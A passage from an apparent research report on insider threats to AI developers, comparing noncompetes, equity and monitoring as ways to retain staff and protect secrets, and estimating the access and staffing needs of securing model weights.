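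Thefts clustered around the time of resignation. In 56 per cent of cases the thief took at least some of the material within a month of leaving, and 65 per cent of thieves had already accepted another job or started a competing company. But 29 per cent began stealing more than a month before they left, and one passed documents to a foreign company for almost two years before resigning.

The study divides the cases into two patterns. In 27 cases, someone acting mostly alone took information to a new job or a side business, often believing they had a right to it because they had helped create it. More than a third of these people had no specific plan for the information. In the other 21, a leader recruited insiders for a larger scheme, such as a competing product. About half of these leaders could reach only part of what they wanted and had to seek more access or more accomplices. This supports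 compartmentalisation, because a thief who must ask for a transfer or recruit a colleague gives the company more chances to notice.

The evidence for rewarding staff is weaker. Moore and colleagues found signs of dissatisfaction in only 23 per cent of cases. Some thieves may have hidden their discontent, and court files may have left it out, but many apparently stole because they saw an opportunity rather than because their employer had treated them badly.

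*Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) examined 29 CERT cases in which the beneficiary was a foreign company or government. More than 70 per cent of the thieves were scientists or engineers, compared with 21 per cent in domestic cases. In 22 of the 29 cases, the beneficiary was in the thief's country of birth. That figure does not show how likely foreign-born employees are to steal, because the study covered a small group of known thieves and did not count the employees who did not steal.

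### The last 60 days

CERT later tried to work out how far back a company should look when someone resigns. In *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) started with 93 theft cases. They excluded 45 in which the required sequence of events was absent or unrecorded, and 22 without precise dates. For each of the remaining 26, they counted the days between the last known theft and the day the person left.

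They then fitted a curve to the gaps between last theft and departure. In the fitted model, as you count back from the departure date, each day has about a 2.05 per cent chance of being the day of the last theft, provided you haven't already reached it. The share of last thefts within *n* days of departure is therefore 1 − 0.9795ⁿ, which is about 35 per cent for 21 days, 71 per cent for 60 days and 93 per cent for 130 days. They also ran simulations from the same curve and reported that reviewing the last 60 days before departure could detect about 70 per cent of last thefts.

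That 70 per cent comes from the fitted curve, and a statistical test found that the curve differed significantly from the 26 real cases. Moore and colleagues used it anyway because they had so few cases, and called the results preliminary. Their figure also refers to thefts that a reviewer could find in the records, and a reviewer might overlook some of those.

The selection rules may make resignation look more important than it is. The sample included only thieves who left before their employer discovered the theft, which excludes anyone caught while still employed and anyone who steals for years and stays. If the charges against Alfozan are true, his case would not have qualified, and neither would that of a planted operative who kept the job.

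A 60-day review could have missed Ding's main series of uploads, which he stopped at least seven months before he left. It might have found the later uploads and led investigators back to the earlier ones, but by then he had held the files for months. Moore and colleagues assume that most of the harm happens after a thief leaves, which makes it worth catching the theft late. But a thief who sends model weights abroad does the damage within a day, whether or not they ever resign.

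### Why AI developers may differ

CERT counted people who misused access to networks, systems or data. That definition excludes mistakes. It also excludes researchers who copy nothing but join a competitor and remember how to stabilise a training run, which is the most common way for an algorithmic insight to spread. The studies can help a company decide when to check for copied files, but they cannot show whether more information leaves through copying or through conversation.

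The stolen goods were different too. In the 2011 sample, 31 per cent of cases involved software or source code, while others involved customer lists, business plans and physical property. A salesperson can use a customer list on the first day of a new job, but an AI researcher may have less need to take files, because a rival will have its own code and may want only the idea.

Victims in those cases could often see that someone was using their property. One thief showed a slightly altered version of his old employer's product at a trade show, where former colleagues recognised it. Where Moore and colleagues could identify who discovered a theft, it was a non-technical employee 72 per cent of the time. An AI developer that used a stolen training method would have no reason to show it publicly. Customers would see only a better model, which the developer's engineers might have achieved without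 the stolen method.

The cases are also more than a decade old and come from many kinds of American companies. Frontier developers probably keep more detailed logs than most of those companies did, and their staff hold far more valuable shares. Moore and colleagues warn that their timing results may not apply in countries where staff stay longer after resigning. That would include the UK, where Google DeepMind has staff in London.

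CERT looked at thieves and found that many were about to leave their jobs. Even if all of them had been, that would not show that departing staff are usually dangerous. If 500 people left a developer in a year and five of them took files, and nobody else did, 99 per cent of the leavers would still have taken none.

### The losses nobody records

A loss enters the public record only if someone notices it, the company reports it or sues, and a prosecutor or journalist takes an interest. In *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) describe CERT's collection of more than 3,000 public incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. They chose such cases because the facts are fairly reliable, and they acknowledge that good data on insiders are hard to get.

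Suppose that in one year developers lose 100 secrets through conversation and memory, ten through copied files and five through break-ins. The public hears of one of the 100, five of the ten and two of the five. Copying then makes up five of the eight known cases, or 63 per cent, though it caused only 9 per cent of the losses. A company that planned its defences from the known cases would focus on copying, even though most secrets left through conversation and memory. These numbers are invented, and break-ins could just as easily be the main route in reality.

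Companies' motives also distort the record. Suing a former employee can recover property, deter other staff from leaving and embarrass a competitor. Companies have less reason to report a break-in, since doing so mostly embarrasses them, and OpenAI's executives may have had this in mind in 2023. Successful spying is the hardest to count, because a state that has secretly obtained a method has good reason to use it without revealing the theft. RAND's expert ratings cannot make up for these missing cases.

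Access controls are justified for model weights whichever route is most common, since any thief has to get a very large file out of the company. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence services can say whether insights are lost mostly through departures, copying or intrusion. A developer would therefore be unwise to cut spending on defenses against any of the three on the basis of the public cases.

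### Data that could settle the question

Developers could report every known loss and near miss to a trusted body that published only totals. Each report would need to state what was taken or targeted, the route, the person's employment status, the dates of the first and last theft, and how the company found out. To calculate how often departing staff steal, the body would also need to know how many people had access and how many left that year.

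Random audits would reduce the bias towards people who already look suspicious. A company could examine the file transfers of randomly chosen leavers and of a similar group who stayed. If it checked 150 leavers thoroughly and found no copying, it could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2 per cent of its leavers copied files. Comparing the two groups would show whether leavers copy files more often than other staff or are only caught more often because companies check them more closely.

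Neither method would detect secrets that leave through memory or conversation. To study those leaks, researchers would need confidential access to several developers' records of which methods they adopted and when. They could then test whether a company adopts a rival's unpublished methods sooner if it has hired someone who knew them. Companies hire people who work on problems they already care about, so the researchers would have to compare them with companies that were pursuing the same problem but had not hired from the rival. With a company's consent, testers could also approach its staff under false identities and record how many reveal something sensitive.

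A government intelligence service that learns what a foreign laboratory knows may also be able to determine whether the knowledge came from a recruit, a former employee or a hacked server. It could tell developers what proportion of losses came by each route without naming its sources. It should estimate how much harm each loss did, because one stolen set of weights could do more damage than many indiscreet conversations.

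## Do restraints or rewards work better?

A measure that keeps researchers in their jobs may still let secrets leak, and it may deter the people a company most wants to hire. A comparison of restraints with rewards therefore has to cover retention, secrecy and recruitment. Economists have often measured job moves but have rarely been able to observe leaks. No AI developer has randomly assigned noncompetes, bonuses or monitoring to its staff, so the strongest evidence comes from studies of inventors, technology workers, chief executives and freelance recruiters.

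### Michigan and Hawaii

Comparing employees who have noncompetes with those who don't reveals little about the effect of noncompetes, because companies choose whom to bind. A change in state law is more useful, since it affects the whole state at once and economists can compare that state with others.

Michigan banned noncompetes in 1905. In March 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed several old statutes, including, apparently by accident, the ban. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found no mention of noncompetes in more than 20 pages of legislative analysis, and a local lawyer told them that the change came "really out of the blue". If nobody was asking for the repeal, it was probably not a response to something else affecting Michigan's inventors.

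Marx and colleagues used patents to track job changes, since an inventor named on one company's patent and later on another's has probably changed employers. They followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the reform, either in Michigan or in ten other states that did not enforce noncompetes. After the reform, Michigan inventors outside the car industry changed employers 19.8 per cent less often, relative to those in the other states. The effect was larger for inventors in narrow technical fields. This is worrying for AI researchers, because nearly every company that wants their skills competes with their employer.

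The fall was only relative, because moves became more common elsewhere while Michigan's inventors did not move less than before. Patent data also leave out the many engineers who never file a patent, and do not record whether someone resigned or lost the job.

Some inventors escaped the new restraint by leaving Michigan. In *Regional disadvantage?*, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) measured the share of patents showing that the inventor had moved to a state that did not enforce noncompetes. In Michigan the share rose from 0.24 to 0.32 per cent after the reform, while in the comparison states it fell from 0.20 to 0.13 per cent. The result held when they left out moves to California. These shares are small, but the inventors who left were disproportionately those a state would want to keep. Relative to the comparison states, Michigan's rate rose by 187 per cent among inventors with more citations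 per patent than the median, and by 46 per cent among the rest.

Noncompetes could also make it harder for employers to hire. A Michigan lawyer interviewed for the 2008 study said companies had liked noncompetes as a "hiring shield" until they noticed they had also lost a "hiring sword", because their competitors' staff were now just as hard to recruit.

Hawaii made the opposite change in July 2015, when it banned noncompetes in new contracts at technology businesses but not in other industries. In *Locked In?*, Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022) compared Hawaii's technology workers with workers in its other industries, with technology workers in other states, and with both groups together. They found that the ban increased mobility by 11 per cent and new employees' pay by 4 per cent. Their mobility measure includes people who were dismissed, and Hawaii is an unusual labour market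 because it is a group of islands, but their data from 30 other states show a similar pattern. Eight years after starting a job, technology workers in a state with average enforcement of noncompetes had held about 8 per cent fewer jobs than similar workers in a state with no enforcement, and had earned 4.6 per cent less in total.

Noncompetes make people somewhat less likely to leave for a rival. If ten people know a method and a noncompete cuts each one's yearly chance of joining a rival by a fifth, from 15 to 12 per cent, the chance that at least one of them does so that year falls only from 80 to 72 per cent. The effect on someone with a strictly enforced clause is probably larger, because the Michigan and Hawaii figures are averages that include many people who never signed a noncompete.

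### Clauses that no court will enforce

A noncompete can affect workers even where it is void. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) found in a survey of 11,500 American workers that those with noncompetes changed employers less often and, when they did, more often joined companies that did not compete with their old employer. This was true both in states that enforce the clauses and in those that do not. The survey cannot rule out that companies give noncompetes to people who would have stayed anyway.

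Workers' mistaken beliefs explain part of the effect. Prescott and Starr (2024) report in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* that employees tend to think even clearly unenforceable noncompetes bind them, and that their employer is more likely to sue if they join a competitor. When the researchers told some employees what the law was, many changed their minds about it, but the clause still seemed to affect their decisions about new jobs.

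Senior AI researchers are probably harder to bluff with unenforceable contract terms, because a company offering someone several million dollars will have its lawyers read the old contract first. Junior engineers and contractors have less legal help, so they are more likely to believe that such terms bind them, but their departure may also matter less to the company they leave.

### An experiment with 14,000 job offers

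Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, randomised the noncompete itself and also watched for leaks. They worked with a finance firm that sent freelance recruiters about 14,000 offers for a job reading eight confidential résumés and picking promising candidates. One group's contract had no noncompete. Another group's had a six-month noncompete on page seven of eight, where few people look. For the remaining group, the firm mentioned the noncompete in its first message, put it on page one and asked for a separate signature. Every contract included a nondisclosure agreement.

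About four weeks after the recruiters finished, a competing firm invited them to find candidates for a similar post. They could do this most easily by handing over the first firm's résumés. The researchers had altered each résumé slightly so they could recognise it if it turned up. About four weeks after the invitation, the first firm reminded the recruiters of their obligations, and the competitor repeated its interest.

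The noncompete had no detectable effect on who worked for the competitor until the reminder arrived. After that, it reduced the number who worked there by 36 per cent if the clause was on page one and by 52 per cent if it was on page seven. The page-one clause probably had a smaller effect because people who signed it knowingly were more likely to think that nobody would enforce it. A company that relies on noncompetes should therefore expect much of their effect to come from reminding people about them in the exit interview.

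The prominent clause also reduced acceptances by 15 per cent, about as much as cutting the pay by $12 an hour, and it deterred people who charged high rates more than those who charged low ones. The clause on page seven had much less effect, because half of the people who opened that contract spent 2.6 seconds or less on the page. Hiding a clause is not a sensible way for an AI developer to avoid losing recruits, since they have good lawyers and talk to one another.

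About 4 per cent of those who did the first firm's work passed on at least one of its résumés, and the noncompete made no detectable difference to that figure. Cowgill and colleagues conclude that any protection came from the nondisclosure agreement, and say they can rule out even small effects from the noncompete. That is true in percentage points, but less so relative to the leak rate. Before the reminder, about 3 per cent of the recruiters without a noncompete leaked. The estimate for the page-one clause rules out a reduction of more than about 1.5 points, but a reduction of that size would have halved the leaks.

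The experiment also randomised pay, so restraint and reward can be compared directly. In the group without a noncompete, offering $60 an hour instead of $25 raised the share who signed from 13 to about 19 per cent. After the work ended, those who had earned more were not clearly less likely to join the competitor or to leak. But the competitor's pay mattered a great deal. Before the reminder, a competitor's offer of $62 an hour instead of $27 made recruiters about 17 percentage points more likely to accept and about 4 points more likely to share a résumé, partly because more of them took the job. After the reminder, an extra $29 an hour from the competitor would have offset the effect of the page-one clause.

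This suggests that past generosity does not make staff loyal, which should worry a company that relies on high salaries alone. But the first firm offered no reward for staying away from the competitor, so the experiment did not test a retention bonus or unvested shares. The setting was also very different from AI research. The recruiters were freelancers paid for an hour's work, the secrets were documents rather than methods, and nobody faced a real lawsuit.

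### Know-how and lawsuits

Unlike a recruiter, who has to decide to hand over a file, a researcher can use a former employer's know-how without noticing. Noncompetes may do more to prevent this. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examines changes to American states' noncompete laws between 1991 and 2014. When a state made noncompetes easier to enforce, the number of patents there, weighted by how often later patents cited them, fell by 16 to 18 per cent. The fall was twice as large for patents that cited other American companies' work as for those that did not. This suggests that noncompetes slow the spread of knowledge between companies, although much of that knowledge may be ordinary expertise that no court would call a secret.

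The same laws led companies to invest more in research, as supporters of noncompetes predict, but those companies still produced fewer patents. Reinmuth and Rockall (2024) used a different record of the legal changes and found a 13 per cent fall in patenting. Both results fit Gilson's argument that companies do better when no company can restrain its staff. A company could still gain an advantage if it were the only one using noncompetes, which is roughly Google DeepMind's position in London when it recruits from California.

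Lawsuits are another rough measure of secrecy. *Can You Keep a Secret?* reports that in states that banned noncompetes, the number of trade-secret claims fell in the long run even though people changed jobs more often. If noncompetes had been preventing many leaks, claims should have risen. But a company can sue only over a leak it knows about, and an AI developer may never learn that a rival is using its training method.

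### What unvested shares do

Nobody has run a comparable experiment with shares, but a change in accounting rules created similar conditions. In the mid-2000s, new American rules made companies count stock options as an expense, and 723 companies cancelled the waiting periods on existing options before the rules applied to them. Their chief executives could then leave with 33 per cent more options. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, found that the rate at which chief executives left voluntarily rose from 5 to 21 per cent. When the rules took effect for each company depended on the end of its financial year, which had little to do with whether its chief executive wanted to leave.

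That is a large effect, but executives are unusual employees. A chief executive may be near retirement and has few equivalent jobs to move to, while an AI researcher may get an offer every month. The companies also removed an incentive that their executives already had, and adding one may not have an equal and opposite effect.

Evidence on ordinary employees suggests that stock options mostly delay departures. *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) found that the quitting rate among employees with options was 88 to 239 per cent higher shortly after a vesting date than it would otherwise have been. People who had decided to leave typically waited three to five months for their options to vest. The increase appeared only in voluntary departures and was larger when the options were worth more.

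A delay of that length has some security value. If an insight loses half its worth to a rival every eight months, what a researcher knew when they first wanted to go is worth 23 to 35 per cent less if they leave three to five months later. A six-month noncompete would reduce its worth by 41 per cent. An employee waiting for shares is still working, though, which helps the current project but means they also leave with whatever the company has discovered in the meantime. Because resignations cluster around vesting dates, a security team that knows those dates also knows when to review file transfers most carefully.

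### Grievances and surveillance

Staff who stay at a company can still steal from it. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), by Moore and other researchers at Carnegie Mellon's CERT programme, argued that companies should balance restrictions and punishment with measures that give staff reasons to act in the company's interest. These measures were not mainly financial. The researchers looked at how absorbed people are in their work, how connected they feel to colleagues, and whether they believe the organisation values them and cares about their well-being. The last of these had the clearest link to less misconduct in their incident studies and a survey of organisations.

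The link between treating staff well and having fewer incidents is plausible, but the evidence that one causes the other is weak. The survey was small, and an organisation that has had few incidents may find it easier to treat its staff well. CERT also found recorded dissatisfaction in fewer than a quarter of the intellectual property thefts in its court cases. Good treatment may do more to prevent sabotage or angry disclosures than to stop someone who feels entitled to take the code.

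Close monitoring may encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop. *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) first surveyed American workers and found that those under surveillance admitted to more rule-breaking, such as taking unapproved breaks or stealing equipment. This could mean that employers watch unruly staff more closely, so Thiel and colleagues ran an experiment with about 200 workers. They told half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance and gave everyone a chance to cheat. The people who thought they were being watched cheated more. Thiel and colleagues attribute this to monitored people feeling less responsible for their own conduct, and they found that the effect weakened when people felt that their employer treated them fairly.

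Other evidence favours monitoring. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 restaurants that installed software to detect staff theft, and found that theft fell and productivity improved. These results may differ from those of Thiel and colleagues because the restaurants' software looked for particular kinds of theft, while Thiel and colleagues' participants knew only that they were being watched. If so, rather than record everything staff do, an AI developer would do better to watch for specific acts, such as bulk downloads of research documents, and to tell staff what it watches for and why.

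Both studies examine situations very different from espionage. Nobody loses a career for cheating on a short task, and a waiter who pockets cash doesn't face a foreign intelligence service. But the studies do cast doubt on the idea that more surveillance always means more security.

### Retention and talent flows at AI developers

Retention figures for AI developers are hard to interpret. In June 2025, Nolan reported estimates by the venture capital firm SignalFire that Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Anthropic and DeepMind had similar rates, although DeepMind used noncompetes for some of its British staff and Anthropic, in California, could not use them. SignalFire also found that engineers were nearly 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic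 as from Anthropic to DeepMind.

Zeki Data, a British talent-analysis company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. For 2025, the ratio was 22 to one at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60 per cent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Noncompetes and garden leave therefore did not permanently stop them from joining rivals. These restraints may have delayed some of them, but Zeki's published figures do not show by how long.

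A ratio of hires to departures is also a poor measure of retention, because it depends on how fast a company is growing. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year. One hires 200 and has a ratio of 2 to 1. The other hires 1,500 and has a ratio of 15 to 1, although its staff were no more likely to stay.

Growth does not fully explain the difference in retention. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152 per cent a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97 per cent. If both grew at those rates in 2025, the ratios imply that Anthropic lost about seven people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21. These estimates are rough, since growth in 2025 may have differed from the average, but they still show a real gap. Noncompetes cannot explain it, because neither company could enforce them in California.

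### Why DeepMind lost people

DeepMind lost staff despite using rewards as well as restraints, so its losses don't prove that restraints in particular fail. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), an engineer describes large retention and equity bonuses for some staff, and an earlier round of higher pay when Meta was bidding for researchers.

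The staff Nolan interviewed gave other reasons. Google's models had fallen behind, and Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet listed their shares, which offered new staff a chance of a much larger gain than Google's shares did. Others objected to Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over it in June. DeepMind had also begun holding back some research papers for six months, which Zeki's researchers think may have made it less attractive to scientists. This secrecy measure may therefore have protected some of DeepMind's insights but led it to lose people who knew others.

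Any of these could have outweighed a contract term. DeepMind was already using noncompetes when it hired 12 people for each one it lost, so noncompetes alone cannot explain why the ratio fell. We also cannot tell how many more people would have left without them.

Anthropic's low staff losses are also hard to attribute to one policy, but in its case other factors encouraged people to stay. Its models were succeeding, its shares were rising, and its staff had often joined because they believed in its mission, which probably made them less likely to leave, whatever the company paid. The low losses are more impressive because most of its researchers live near San Francisco, where they could change employers without moving house.

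Prominent individual cases show that large rewards can fail. Noam Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI 22 months after the deal that brought him back to Google. That deal cost more than $2 billion, or over $90 million a month for that period, though the money also covered a licence and the rest of his team. At Thinking Machines Lab, four co-founders left within a year, even though founders usually own more of a company than anyone it hires. One of them, Barret Zoph, rejoined OpenAI and was leaving it again by June 2026, according to Axios. These cases are weak evidence of how well ordinary rewards usually work, because the rewards were very large and because reporters write about famous people who leave but seldom about the hundreds who turn down an offer and stay.

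No published study measures how China's travel controls have affected recruitment or emigration. The reported rules are recent, the authorities do not publish who is covered, and people who stay might have stayed without the controls. Michigan's experience suggests that if people try to leave before a restraint applies to them, the losses will appear among students and junior engineers who take jobs abroad, not among the senior staff whom officials already control.

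### Setting the measures side by side

| Measure | Do staff stay? | Do secrets stay? | Does new talent still join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompete | Yes, with estimates from about 10 to 50 per cent fewer moves | No detectable effect on leaked documents; know-how spreads more slowly | Fewer people accept if they notice the clause |
| Paid garden leave | Not measured separately | Not measured | Not measured |
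| Higher pay | Higher past pay made no clear difference | Higher past pay made no clear difference; a rival's higher pay increased leaks | More people accept |
| Unvested shares | Yes, until they vest | Not measured | Not measured |
| Support for staff | Not measured in the studies of misconduct | Less misconduct in a small survey | Not measured |
| Monitoring | Not measured | Conflicting results | Not measured |
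| Travel controls | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Rewards clearly work better than restraints in recruitment. Cowgill and colleagues tested pay and noncompetes on the same people at the same time. Pay attracted recruits, while a noncompete clause they could see put them off, especially those who command high pay. There is little reason to think AI researchers would react the opposite way.

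Both noncompetes and unvested shares reduce departures, but the estimates do not show which reduces them more, because the Michigan study counted inventors who changed employers within a state, while Jochem and colleagues counted chief executives who left voluntarily. Unvested shares also discourage researchers from retiring or moving to a university, which a noncompete does not prevent. Shares are the better fit for keeping a team working, but an enforceable noncompete is more direct if the aim is only to keep one person's knowledge away from a rival for six months.

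Neither restraints nor rewards have proved better at keeping company secrets. The best available test found no benefit from adding a noncompete to a nondisclosure agreement, and nobody has tested whether unvested shares prevent leaks. Companies that justify noncompetes or unvested shares as security measures are relying on an argument about employees' motives.

### Tests that developers could run

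A developer awarding retention grants could give everyone the same value but randomly choose who receives it over one year and who over three. It could then compare how many people in each group leave, how many join rivals, and how many copy files they do not need. Some staff would dislike the random assignment, but companies already give large awards to some people and not to others.

The main obstacle to testing this is sample size. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in annual departures from 15 to 5 per cent of staff, a company would need about 140 people in each group. To detect a fall from 15 to 12 per cent, which is closer to what happened in Michigan, it would need about 2,000. Leaks are rarer than departures, so studying them would take even larger groups. If 1 per cent of staff leaked something in a year and a measure halved that, each group would need about 4,700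 people, even if the company caught every leak. Only several developers working together could run a test of that size. The test could be smaller if it measured a more common outcome, such as whether staff reveal something sensitive to a tester who poses as a recruiter.

Developers could answer some questions sooner from existing records. OpenAI gave special awards to about a third of its staff in August 2025, and could compare people who barely qualified with those who narrowly missed out. It also shortened and then abolished the period before new employees' shares begin to vest. If the change affected only people hired after a certain date, comparing those who joined shortly before and shortly after that date would show whether early vesting leads people to leave sooner.

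The British government's plans for noncompetes could provide the best test of restraints at a frontier developer. If the government banned or capped the clauses for senior staff, researchers could compare DeepMind's employees in London with those in California, whom the law would not affect. Both groups share the same models, share price and company reputation, so most other influences on departures would affect them equally. If departures from London rose relative to California, the clauses had been keeping people from leaving. DeepMind could also check whether more candidates accepted its offers in London, and audit file transfers at both sites to see whether copying rose with departures.

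## How many people should have access, and who can staff the controls?

A developer that gives fewer people access to its model weights has fewer insiders who could misuse that access. But its research may slow down, fewer colleagues can notice a mistake or a theft, and each departure does more harm. The controls also need trusted people to run them, which limits how small the group can be.

### The odds with 50 people and with 1,000

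Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of becoming compromised, meaning they steal the weights or help someone else to, knowingly or not. Nobody has measured the real figure, so this one is illustrative. If each person's chance is independent of the others', the chance that at least one of *n* people is compromised in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If a theft needs two compromised people, the relevant figure is the chance that at least two are compromised in a year, which is 1 − 0.999ⁿ − *n* × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹.

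| People with access | At least one compromised in a year | At least two compromised in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

The first three rows match the limits in RAND's SL3 benchmark for people who can copy the weights, work with them directly, or run their own code against them. Cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 makes it about 13 times less likely that anyone is compromised. Requiring two people to act together then makes a theft about 40 times less likely. But among 1,000 people there is still a 26 per cent chance that at least two are compromised, so a two-person rule can't make up for giving access to almost everyone. The two would still have to find each other, though a recruiter who had approached both could introduce them.

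Over five years, the chance that at least one of the 50 becomes compromised rises to about 22 per cent, and an undetected spy may keep the job that whole time.

### Colleagues who share a motive or a recruiter

People who work together are rarely independent in the way this calculation assumes. If a compromised employee has a one in five chance of recruiting a colleague, the chance that two of the 50 are compromised rises from 0.12 to about 1.1 per cent. Such recruitment is a realistic danger, since a leader brought in other insiders in 21 of CERT's 48 theft cases.

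A shared grievance can have a similar effect. Suppose all 50 people are completely reliable in 19 years out of 20. In the other year, the company does something that many of them find unforgivable, and each has a 2 per cent chance of helping an outsider. Each person's average risk is still 0.1 per cent a year. But in the bad year there is a 26 per cent chance that at least two are compromised. Averaged over the 20 years, that is 1.3 per cent a year, 11 times the original estimate. Researchers who all joined a company because they wanted to make AI safe could plausibly share such a grievance.

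A company can reduce this risk by pairing people from different teams who have different managers. Rotating the pairs offers limited protection, because a thief with one accomplice could wait until they work together. In a group of 11 with random pairs, the thief would be paired with the accomplice on about one shift in ten. Announcing the pairs at the last moment would make a theft harder to plan.

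### What developers disclose

No frontier developer appears to publish how many people can read or copy its weights. In a 2024 report, RAND listed reducing that number among the steps companies could take right away, but without the figures, outsiders can't tell whether any company has done so.

Anthropic describes its controls in a February 2026 risk report. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour, and the systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even if the password is correct. The description doesn't include the number of people with access, which would be particularly useful because Anthropic's security standard leaves those people out of scope.

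Any count would also depend on whom the company includes. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the word "insiders" in Anthropic's policy does not naturally cover the staff of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. If so, a published count of insiders could leave out some of the people who maintain the machines.

Far more people can use a model than can access its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, mentions roughly 50,000 people who rated or tested models through outside vendors. Only the vendors had vetted them. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few such contractors had been able to access its Mythos Preview model for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

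Figures on security teams are patchy too. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by a former Anthropic employee, describes the company's security team growing from two part-time people to a few dozen, with plans to double soon. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* put Anthropic's whole staff at roughly 300 around then. If the 5.2 per cent share that Anthropic reported in May 2025 still held for its 5,300 employees, the team would now number about 275. A team's size does not show how much of the company's computing it can watch, and that computing now spans several providers whose security varies.

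### Eleven people for one secure site

The strictest controls need people on site around the clock. Thiergart and colleagues want two authorised people in each of the SL5 draft's Red Zones at all times. A week has 168 hours, so each zone needs 336 person-hours a week. Someone with a 40-hour contract might spend 32 hours a week on duty, after holidays, illness, training and handovers. A site with one Red Zone therefore needs 336 ÷ 32 = 10.5 people, or 11 in practice.

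If the company applied the rule only while someone was inside, an office open 50 hours a week would need just four people. A data centre would probably reduce its staffing by less, because machines also fail at night.

Eleven people leave almost no margin. If three resign, each of the other eight has to cover 42 hours of duty a week and work more than 52 hours in total, assuming holidays, training and other non-duty time take up the same share of their time. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and it takes a year to hire and vet a replacement, about two posts will be vacant at any time, so the company needs 13 posts to keep about 11 filled. Escorting a technician who lacks the highest clearance and works in the zone for 40 hours a week also takes up all the duty time of one cleared person and a quarter of another's.

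A company with five such sites would need about 55 people with its highest clearance, which is more than RAND's SL3 benchmark allows to work directly with the weights. The rule is meant to guard against insiders, but it would increase the number of highly trusted ones. To limit the danger, the company could bar people who only supervise a room from opening the weights.

A shortage of cleared staff can weaken the two-person rule without anyone changing it. A manager with only one cleared person on a night shift can postpone an urgent repair, or let that person work alone and ask a colleague to sign the log in the morning. The manager might also count a new recruit whose vetting is unfinished as the second person. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access during vetting, but only with extra controls, which also take up staff time.

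In this case, retaining staff helps protect secrets directly. If three or four of these 11 people leave, the company may not be able to follow its own rule, so a retention bonus for one of them may do more for security than a much larger one for a famous researcher.

### Slow vetting and scarce specialists

Hiring more cleared people is slow, and they need further checks after they start. In the SL5 draft, staff at every level complete a disclosure form modelled on the American government's security clearance form. The company repeats its screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. A site with 13 highly cleared staff would have to rescreen about one a month, which is manageable. But a company with 5,300 employees would need at least 3,500 rescreenings a year, or about 14 every working day.

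Even the American government has struggled to vet people at scale. By June 2018 it had more than 725,000 pending investigations, which considerably delayed the hiring of cleared staff, according to Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*. Once cleared, people typically went five to ten years without another in-depth review. ClearanceJobs' *State of the Security Clearance Process* (2025) reports that an earlier backlog of more than 500,000 cases at the Defense Department had led Congress to reform the process.

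These figures are old and cover the whole federal workforce, so they don't show how scarce cleared people are today or how many would work for an AI developer. Developers don't seem to publish how many security posts they can't fill. The backlogs do suggest that a company shouldn't expect quick government vetting.

### What narrow access costs researchers

When OpenAI restricted knowledge of sensitive projects, some staff complained that it was very hard to do their jobs. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, according to McKay in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI has since refined the policy. The complaint suggests that part of the problem was that the compartments were too crude, so a researcher who needed one result from a project had to join the whole project or do without.

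The experts in RAND's insight study disagreed most about measures like these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts on both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption at a particular company. More expert interviews are unlikely to settle that, because the answer depends on how much an insight is worth and how much work a control delays, and nobody has published figures for either.

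Access controls slow work partly by making researchers wait for approval. Suppose 500 researchers each need approval to use the weights twice a week, and wait 20 minutes each time. The company loses 333 hours a week, more than eight full-time employees work in that time. It loses less if the researchers can do other work while they wait, and more if the delay spoils an experiment.

Narrow access also makes a company more dependent on a few people. If only one person understands a system and has a 15 per cent chance of leaving each year, the company has the same chance of losing that knowledge. If people decide independently, the chance that all of them leave in the same year is about 2 per cent with two people and 0.3 per cent with three. Going from one person to three therefore reduces the risk a great deal, but going from 30 to 50 makes almost no difference.

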